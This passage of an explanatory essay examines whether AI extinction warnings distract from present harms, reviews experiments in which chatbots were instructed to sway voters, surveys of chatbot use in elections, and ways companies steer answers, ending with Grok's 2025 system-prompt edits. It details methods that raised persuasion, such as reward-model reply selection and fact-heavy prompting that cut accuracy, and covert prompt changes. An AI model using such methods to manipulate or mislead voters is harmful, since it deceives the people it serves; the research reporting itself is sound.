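| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
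| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, although only the February rise is statistically clear. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings would have fallen.

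The exception is the impact rating in May, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance by a thousandth. This result gives the distraction argument its best support. Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in June with a larger sample, and the June figures imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. The June study wasn't an exact repeat, though, because it had no British participants and each person rated all the statements, whereas in May each person rated only one of each kind. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be small even if it were real.

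The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi repeat the title's unqualified claim in their introduction, but when reporting their results they say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes also qualified the claim in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

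They also found that people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and AI more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of both about the same. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to calling this greater concern about immediate harms. He argued that people rate bias and misinformation as more likely than extinction because they are already happening. He thought the main result was predictable, since learning a new reason to fear a technology rarely makes the other reasons less frightening.

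Narayanan, who had co-written the reply to the 2023 statement, welcomed the experiments and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had measured, from distraction among the coalitions of campaigners who influence policy. He said he had not seen the coalitions distracted either.

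### What the experiments cannot settle

Participants read five headlines once and then answered questions. Mensch was talking about years of speeches, and repetition could wear people down in ways that one sitting would not reveal.

A more serious problem is that the argument assumes attention is scarce, and rating scales mostly remove that scarcity. A person can give every danger on the list a ten, but a newspaper cannot put every story on its front page. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank risks in the first two studies, which forces a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

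The control group is also an awkward comparison because it read about neither extinction nor biased software. If extinction stories crowd out other stories, the people affected read about extinction instead of biased software. The differences in the table show what extinction headlines add to readers' worries, but not what readers would have learned from the articles those headlines replaced.

The participants were members of the public. A legislator with few staff and little time faces a much harder trade-off than someone filling in a survey.

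### News coverage and expert opinion

Newspapers have limited space, so it should be easier to see there if extinction warnings crowd out other harms. *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release about a paper by academic ethicists, accuses industry leaders and other prominent people of "monopolizing global discourse" about AI with talk of catastrophe.

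Judging by the available counts, extinction warnings do not seem to have monopolized news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that described some negative effect of AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them. About half covered harms to society, a category that included economic damage (25.3% of all the articles) and deception and manipulation, especially in politics (18.5%). Deception and manipulation, the subject closest to Mensch's concern, thus appeared in about two and a half times as many articles as existential risks, in a period that included the statement and the uproar over it.

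These shares don't show what journalists would have written otherwise. In the worst case, every article on existential risk replaced one on manipulation, which would otherwise have had about 26% of the coverage instead of 18.5%, a substantial loss. The averages could also hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction crowded out a lot of other coverage. The numbers are rough because the researchers used a language model to sort the articles. When they checked it against human labels, it had put about 15% of the examples in a plainly wrong category.

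The same team looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), using a sample that probably overlaps with the first. They found that in each country, between 31% and 39% of articles covered malicious use, including disinformation and targeted manipulation. Only 9.3% of articles overall covered people relying too much on AI or losing agency to it, the smallest share of any category. Mensch's worry about assistants combines the two subjects, but journalists wrote much less about dependence. Some right-leaning American outlets did complain that AI models favoured left-leaning news sources, which is close to his fear of biased answers.

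Experts are not all focused on extinction either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 kinds of AI risk most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Mensch's two main worries therefore ranked second and third among people who had heard extinction warnings for years. Nobody asked them the same question before 2023, so the survey cannot show whether the warnings changed their priorities.

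### Funding and legislation

Funding is more limited than concern, and some of the critics' organisations depend on a few foundations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, at the height of the argument over extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Hanna's institute received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations take months to decide on grants, and these might have been larger without the competition, but they show no sign of a collapse in funding.

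Politicians also kept working on nearer harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues use both examples to argue that politicians were not neglecting present harms. The veto is less useful as evidence now, because California has since passed a transparency law for frontier AI developers.

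Some legislators had also made the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The Lords did not rule out catastrophe.

### Swoboda and colleagues' analysis

Swoboda and his six co-authors, most of them philosophers, noticed that the distraction argument was common in the press but rare in academic journals. They reconstructed it from critics' articles and published their assessment in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026. At least one author has a stake in the answer, because Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause in AI development.

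Their version starts from four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. A further premise is that if these effects occur, the talk distracts from real harms today. The conclusion follows logically from these premises, so the authors examine whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

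They grant that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think it more plausible that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear than that the fear brought in the investment. They write that AI executives do have great influence over policy, but that tobacco and energy executives also gained such influence while playing down the dangers of their products.

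The reply about steering debate is weaker. One piece of evidence is that Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that Google responds to embarrassment, but not what its lobbyists discuss with ministers. Another is a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that restrictive agreements kept employees from warning regulators. This may suggest that OpenAI would rather nobody discussed any harm, but a company could silence its staff about current products and still give speeches about the risks of future ones.

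Their best point is that attention to one risk can increase attention to others, which challenges the premise that connects the four effects to distraction. A company that frightens politicians about its own technology may also face more regulation of today's products, which would make extinction talk a risky way to avoid scrutiny.

Swoboda and colleagues call the argument "largely unsupported" but concede that some distraction is possible. Someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction. Very abstract talk about future systems could also make present harms seem less important, and a law could place no burden on companies until their models reach some future level of ability. Swoboda and colleagues had not seen politicians take that approach.

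### The best defence of the argument

A defender of Mensch's claim should probably drop the argument about public opinion and focus on institutions, which have to choose what goes on the agenda, which experts to invite and what their staff will work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still describes the question as contested for this reason. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

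The British organisers of the Bletchley Park summit held four roundtables on risk, of which three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. They explained that other international bodies were already dealing with misinformation and bias. This was a reasonable way to divide the work, but a minister who attended still spent the day mostly on extreme risks.

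*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that such choices had consequences. Kayser-Bril writes for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He says that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months after that, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

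The order of events is consistent with his explanation, but also with others. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, after those documents and before von der Leyen spoke, and gave officials their own reasons to think about more powerful systems. The pressure on the AI Act also came from people who dismissed extinction warnings, including Mensch.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, whereas concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who spend their budgets on extinction warnings are losing support they could have won by talking about nearer harms. It would also mean that the warnings hold the public's attention too weakly to divert much of it from other harms.

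The later summits offer a rough test of the institutional version of the claim. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes with approval that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris meeting in 2025. The New Delhi summit continued in that direction. If extinction had been keeping the manipulation of voters off the agenda, manipulation should have had a better chance once extinction was gone. Instead, the governments in New Delhi focused on development and voluntary cooperation.

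## Experiments on chatbots that try to change votes

Mensch's claim that AI's influence on voters is the real near-term risk depends first on whether chatbots can change votes. The best evidence comes from two sets of experiments published on 4 December 2025, eleven weeks before his interview. In both, researchers told chatbots to argue for one side, assigned people at random to talk to them, and recorded people's opinions before and after. Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss an election with a chatbot probably differ from other voters, perhaps by being less decided.

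The two papers' results agree in many respects, but their research teams overlap. Scientific American identified David Rand, a Cornell University professor, as a senior author of both.

### Experiments around three national elections

For the first set of experiments, described in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strong support for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strong support for Donald Trump), and said how likely they were to vote and for whom. They also picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote a few lines about it. The researchers gave these answers to a chatbot and told it to argue for Harris or for Trump. The chatbot could search the internet, and it exchanged three rounds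 of messages with each person over about eight minutes.

Everyone in the American experiment talked to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump, so the main result is the gap between the two groups. On average, the effect of a single chatbot is about half that gap. The researchers later ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki.

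| Election | Participants | Gap in preference, 0–100 scale | 95% interval | Gap in stated votes, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The last column is more useful for elections, because a person who moves from 20 to 30 on the preference scale still votes for the same candidate. The two measures happen to be similar in size here. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbot, which only 766 Canadians and 523 Poles talked to, so their intervals are wide.

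The American average combines two unequal effects. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*.

Canadians and Poles moved three times as far as Americans, probably in part because Americans had already made up their minds. Americans' answers before the conversation accounted for nearly all of the variation in their answers afterwards, which was less true in the other two countries. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts supports this explanation. It concerned a ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs, on which few people have long-standing loyalties. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more supportive than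 those who talked to one arguing against it. Even strong opponents became 14.8 points more supportive than similar people who talked to a control chatbot. If this pattern is general, chatbots can sway votes more easily in referendums and contests between little-known candidates than in a race between two people voters already have opinions about.

The chatbots also tried to affect turnout. Harris and Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot on their own side became a little more likely to vote, by 2.4 and 2.6 points respectively on a 100-point scale. The chatbots also tried to make the opponent's supporters less likely to vote, which 404 Media described as voter suppression. In the American experiment, neither chatbot significantly changed the other side's intention to vote.

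Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, says that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But the researchers report in their methods that they told participants the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and explained its instructions only at the end. The researchers' version is closer to Mensch's fear of an assistant that people trust and do not suspect. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian data, people who trusted AI more were persuaded more. In Poland, older people were persuaded less, which fits his concern about younger generations.

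People do seem harder to persuade when they suspect a chatbot of bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when the researchers had led them to see it as politically biased. A company that gave its assistant a political bias would presumably lose some influence only if it did so openly.

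### How much of the American effect lasted

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% replied. The researchers measured how well the change in each person's answer right after the conversation predicted their change at the follow-up. For candidate preference the figure was 0.34, which they interpreted as about a third of the effect lasting. That share fell to a quarter when they assumed that everyone who had not replied had returned to their original view.

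A simple comparison of the two groups after a month gives a less certain result. The gap in preference was 26% of its original size, too small to distinguish from zero with the number of people still in the study. Stated votes for Harris were still 3.0 points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, but the corresponding effect for Trump had disappeared.

The researchers' preferred method may also overstate how much of the chatbots' effect lasted. People rarely give the same answer twice on a 100-point scale. Two answers from the same afternoon will therefore predict a third answer better than one would, even for a person whom the chatbot did not influence at all. Lin and colleagues defended the method with simulations that did not include this noise in the first two answers. One third is a reasonable guess at how much of the effect lasted, but the true figure could well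 be lower.

### The British experiments

The second set is much larger. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 and had them talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The issues covered subjects such as health care, immigration and taxes, and the researchers balanced them between left and right. The models ranged from one small enough for a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most capable of early 2025 and are now well behind the best.

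Participants rated their agreement with statements about their issue from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statements again. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. This study has a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so its figures measure the effect of talking to one chatbot compared with having no such conversation.

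Conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, and 15.2 points if they had disagreed with it at the start. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the largest effect among the unmodified leading models, at 11.8 points. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. That result is statistically clear and is the better of the two estimates of persistence, though it concerns opinions about policies, not candidates.

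The reported effect of a British conversation about policy was more than three times that of an American one about Harris and Trump. The true ratio is larger, because the American figure combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. But the two studies measured different things. Many people have never thought much about a particular housing or tax proposal, and agreeing with it after nine minutes of argument commits them to nothing. Parties bundle hundreds of such positions, and a voter can change her mind about several without changing her vote.

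### What made chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to find out what the effect depended on. How developers trained and instructed the models mattered more than the models' size or their use of personal information, the two factors that people worried about AI propaganda often focus on.

Larger models tended to be more persuasive, with the effect rising by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. Post-training is the stage at which a developer adjusts how a model behaves after it has learned from vast amounts of text. It accounted for a 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size. OpenAI does not publish the details of its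 post-training, so the researchers could not see what it had changed between August 2024 and March 2025.

They also trained models for persuasion themselves. They had models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the earlier experiments, but this made no significant difference. They also built a reward model, which scores possible replies, and trained it on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This increased the open models' effect on opinion by 2.3 points on average. A small version of Meta's Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, which put it level with the older GPT-4o.

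The result for the small model counts against Mensch's ownership claim, because Llama's weights are public and a model of that size can run on a laptop. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, with 4,829 people, that messages written by openly available models could change attitudes, even on an assault weapons ban. The ability to persuade is therefore widely available, although someone with a laptop lacks the enormous audience that OpenAI has for ChatGPT.

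The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power, which is also a problem for Mensch's 2023 argument against regulating models themselves. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) want rules that cover how companies train and optimise their models as well as the models' output. They also ask who controls this capacity, a question Mensch himself raises.

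The chatbots' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers tried eight, including instructions to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, and use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. The instruction to present a lot of facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction.

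The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted much of its persuasive effect, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts and fewer than ten under the other instructions. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the claims, so other features of fact-heavy replies, such as their length, may explain some of the association. However, Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots were less persuasive when forbidden to use facts. The gap between the opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

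Personalisation added little to the chatbots' persuasive effect. Some of the British chatbots received a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others also received details such as age, education and party. On average this information added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. When Lin and colleagues withheld personal details from the Polish chatbot, its effect fell by 1.6 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

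These results do not fit well with Mensch's idea that assistants owe their influence to the empathy people feel for them. The chatbots that changed the most minds relied more on supplying information to support their side than on acting like a friend. But the participants had used their chatbot for less than ten minutes. Mensch was talking about a product that people use every day, and so was Amodei when he wrote about an assistant that had talked with someone for years. Neither set of experiments can show what a long relationship would add.

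### What happened to accuracy

If people change their minds because they hear good evidence, it is less obvious that anyone has harmed them. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims made by the chatbots, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under most instructions but only 62% when it was told to rely on facts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly, and in one experiment just over half of its claims were accurate under that instruction. The reward model that made open models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate.

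Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect after accounting for the total number of claims. The models most likely made inaccurate claims because they ran out of true ones when they had to produce 25 supporting facts in nine minutes.

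To estimate the maximum effect, Hackenburg and colleagues picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions, training and personal details used. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. The chatbots made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

In the election experiments, chatbots that argued for the right-leaning candidate made less accurate statements in all three countries. The difference was 22.5 points on a 100-point accuracy scale in the United States and much smaller in Canada and Poland. The pro-Trump chatbot was also the less persuasive of the two American chatbots, which is further evidence that inaccuracy did not help persuade people.

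These scores call for some caution because the model that assigned them sometimes marked down opinions as if they were errors. For example, it gave 0 out of 100 to a paragraph that praised Harris's transparency, largely because the paragraph was one-sided. However, the same company's fact-checking model agreed with professional fact-checkers on a set of news articles more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Politically balanced groups of Americans also endorsed, on average, its verdict on each of the 80 statements they reviewed.

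Lin and colleagues then asked twelve other models to write the opening reply to 400 of the American participants, and all of them were less accurate when they argued for Trump. Two of the models came from Mistral, and one of these, Mistral Nemo, had an average accuracy of 40 out of 100, the second-lowest of the group. Mistral Nemo was a small, old model, and Mistral did not choose the task. Still, the results suggest that inaccuracy has little to do with which company owns a model or whether its chief executive warns about extinction.

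### Comparison with political advertising

Campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion, so chatbots matter most if they can do something that advertising cannot. Vargiu and Nai write that a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice is less than one percentage point. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, which according to 404 Media was four times the effect of video advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections. By that comparison, the pro-Trump chatbot's 1.5-point effect would be about one and a half times that of an advertisement.

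The evidence supports Mensch's view that a chatbot persuades better than older media, per person and per encounter. His claim that chatbots have ten times the influence of social networks is unsupported, because none of these experiments compared the two. The factor of four is for the more successful of two chatbots.

Some of the chatbots' advantage may come from having more time with participants. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants either watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate or talked to a chatbot for up to 500 seconds. A campaign volunteer with someone's full attention for eight minutes would probably also be more persuasive than a television advertisement.

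The British experiments also include a more closely controlled comparison, in which some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, a gain that would be worthwhile for a campaign but far from transformative. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, reported that interactive and personalised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had many more participants, so their estimate probably deserves more weight.

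Those percentages also imply that the written message moved people by about 7 points. If 200 words had that effect in ordinary life, campaign leaflets would shift many votes, and decades of research on campaigns suggest they don't. Much of the measured effect must therefore come from the setting. The researchers paid people to read, showed them no counterargument, and asked for their opinion again a moment later. The chatbots' measured effect ought to be discounted for the same reason, but nobody knows by how much.

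### Studies from 2026

Newer experiments mostly strengthen the case that chatbots can persuade, and two of them address gaps in the earlier work.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) compared AI with three groups: ordinary online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive. This is a rapid change, since early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average. The result applies to typed conversation, where debaters can't use their voice or physical presence and a model's ability to produce facts almost instantly matters most.

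The other gap is between opinions and actions, since people may tell a researcher they have changed their minds and then act as they would have anyway. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (April 2026) measured political behaviour as well as attitudes and found sizable effects on both. This removes one reason to dismiss the earlier results. Even so, Lin and colleagues recorded how people said they would vote, which is easier to change than how they actually vote.

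Neither study addresses whether people will sit through long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot when nobody is paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit, and they cite early work suggesting that the conditions in which chatbots persuade best may be the hardest to create outside a survey.

### From one conversation to an election result

Rand said the shifts in the election experiments were enough to sway a significant proportion of voting decisions, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Whether they could change who wins depends on the share of voters who talk to a chatbot like this, multiplied by the size of the shift and the fraction of it that lasts until election day.

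Suppose that ten million people vote, and that the owner of a popular chatbot tilts it towards one candidate.

| Input | Value | Basis | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who vote | 10 million | Assumed | 10,000,000 voters |
| Share who discuss the election with the chatbot | 10% | Assumed | 1,000,000 voters |
| Rise in the share who would vote for the candidate | 2.1 points | Measured by Lin and colleagues for the pro-Harris chatbot | 21,000 votes |
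| Part that lasts until election day | One third | Measured after a month, imprecisely | 7,000 votes |

The candidate gains 7,000 votes, or 0.07% of the total. If all of them would otherwise have gone to the opponent, the margin changes by 14,000 votes, or 0.14 points, which would decide only an extremely close election.

The 2.1 points is the rise in stated votes for Harris during the conversation, and it suits an election in which most people have made up their minds. The corresponding rise for Poilievre in Canada was 7.2 points, which would produce 24,000 lasting votes instead of 7,000. If half of all voters talked to the chatbot in the last days of the campaign, before the effect had time to fade, the Canadian figure would give 360,000 votes, or 3.6% of the total, which could decide many elections.

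The estimates of 7,000 and 360,000 votes differ by a factor of about fifty. The measured shift accounts for a factor of a little over three, the fading for three, and the share of voters reached for five. Experiments can narrow the first two uncertainties, but the third depends on how many people consult chatbots about elections.

Advertising also still has the advantage of reaching more people. An advertising campaign that reached half of these ten million voters and moved them by half a percentage point (both figures assumed) would gain 25,000 votes before any of the effect faded. The chatbot in the example would gain 21,000 before fading, although it is about four times as persuasive per person.

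The calculation leaves out repetition. In most of these experiments each participant had one conversation, but someone who asks an assistant about the news every morning has hundreds a year. If the effects added up, even a slight bias could eventually matter more than a single long argument. The effects might equally level off after the first few conversations, or people might notice the bias and stop listening.

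It also assumes that all the influence runs in one direction. With many assistants on the market, biases in different directions could partly cancel out. This is less likely if there are only a handful of owners, as Mensch fears.

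## Chatbots in real elections and who controls their answers

Surveys now provide rough estimates of the share of voters who ask a chatbot about the election, the largest uncertainty in that calculation. Mensch also claims that the people who warn of extreme risks own the tools of mass influence. That claim depends instead on how firmly a company controls its chatbot's political answers, which persuasion experiments don't measure.

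### How many voters ask chatbots about elections

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after Britain's general election of July 2024. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 32% of chatbot users had researched politics with one before the vote, or "as many as" 13% of eligible voters. The cautious wording is justified, because only 9% named chatbots when asked where they had got their political information, compared with 54% who named television.

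Several organisations ran similar surveys in 2026. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers 1,000 American adults surveyed in April, and caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters. *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, by Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026), uses a survey from the week before the Scottish Parliament election. The Pew Research Center had the largest sample, with 5,273 American adults questioned shortly before the November midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

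| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK, July 2024 | Researched politics with a chatbot before the election | up to 13% of eligible voters |
| US, April 2026 | Use chatbots to learn about politics, however rarely | about 44% of adults |
| US, May 2026 | Planned to seek political information from chatbots | 15% of registered voters |
| Scotland, May 2026 | Used a chatbot for anything to do with the election | at most 29% |
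| Scotland, May 2026 | Used a chatbot to help decide how to vote | 7% |
| US, October 2026 | Were using chatbots for information on the midterms | 8% of adults |
| US, October 2026 | Sought suggestions on how to choose a candidate | about 3% of adults |

The questions differ too much for the table to show a trend, but the share is smaller when the question is more directly about voting. Most political use of chatbots seems to have little to do with elections. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages in the conversations it analysed, and much of that was paperwork for public institutions.

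The last row is based on the 427 people in Pew's sample who used chatbots for the midterms. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of them looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose. Adults under 50 were almost three times as likely as older ones to use chatbots this way. The Scottish survey also found more use among the young, with 13% of 16-to-24-year-olds using a chatbot to help decide their vote.

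Pew's 8% is close to the 10% assumed in the earlier calculation for an election with ten million voters. Using 8% reduces the lasting gain from 7,000 votes to 5,600. If only the 3% who want help choosing can be persuaded, the gain is about 2,200. Those people are probably less decided than most, so the larger Canadian effect may fit them better, which would raise the gain to nearly 8,000. All of these estimates depend on everyone using the same slanted chatbot.

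The surveys probably understate AI's reach, because Google now puts AI-written summaries above its search results, and people who read them may not think of that as asking AI. caucusai expected far more voters to see election information in these summaries than in a chatbot.

### Where a company can steer the answers

A company can first influence its model's answers by choosing the text the model learns from. Leaving out one side's newspapers would presumably tilt the model's political answers. Outsiders can rarely check for this because developers seldom publish the text they use. But it would be a clumsy way to help a particular candidate, since this training takes months and nobody can predict its effect on a given answer.

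People or another AI model then rate different answers to the same question, and the developer trains the chatbot to give the preferred kind more often. Companies use this stage, among others, to keep chatbots out of politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude initially declined, because Anthropic trains it to avoid political questions that could expose biases, as OpenAI and Google do with ChatGPT and Gemini. This training is unreliable. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported on the eve of the midterms that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. A company could also use this kind of training to make its chatbot favor one party, and outsiders would see neither the ratings nor the guidelines given to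 the raters.

The system prompt is a much quicker tool. It is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. Changing it doesn't require retraining the model, so one employee can rewrite it in minutes and alter the answers all users get, which would make it useful in the last week of a campaign. Steering through the system prompt is also the easiest kind to catch, because users can sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its instructions and some companies publish them. Readers still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

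Companies also choose the sources for chatbots that search the web, and can rank some sites above others or exclude sites altogether. Outsiders can count the sources a chatbot cites, but the citations don't show which sites the company told it to ignore. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, counted 1.57 million citations in about 152,000 answers from seven AI services before the midterms, covering 63 closely fought races. Accuracy varied substantially between services and between questions in English and Spanish.

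Anyone can also test a chatbot by asking it the same questions repeatedly. Researchers at MIT studied 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 American election, according to Fortune (2025). After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models linked Biden less strongly with almost every adjective except "incompetent", and linked Trump more strongly with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers could not say whether the news had caused these changes. Repeated questioning can show that a chatbot's answers have changed, but it seldom shows where in the process the change arose or whether anyone intended it.

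### Grok in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also replies to posts on Musk's social network X. Several changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025 affected its political answers.

In February, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could see it because xAI left the prompt open to inspection. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had made the change without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

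On 14 May, Grok began to raise the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When a user asked why, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to do so, as SpaceDaily reported. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence, because it can give a plausible reason unrelated to the real one. In this case, though, xAI confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that whoever made it had circumvented the usual review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing its prompts on the software site GitHub, as IT-Online reported.

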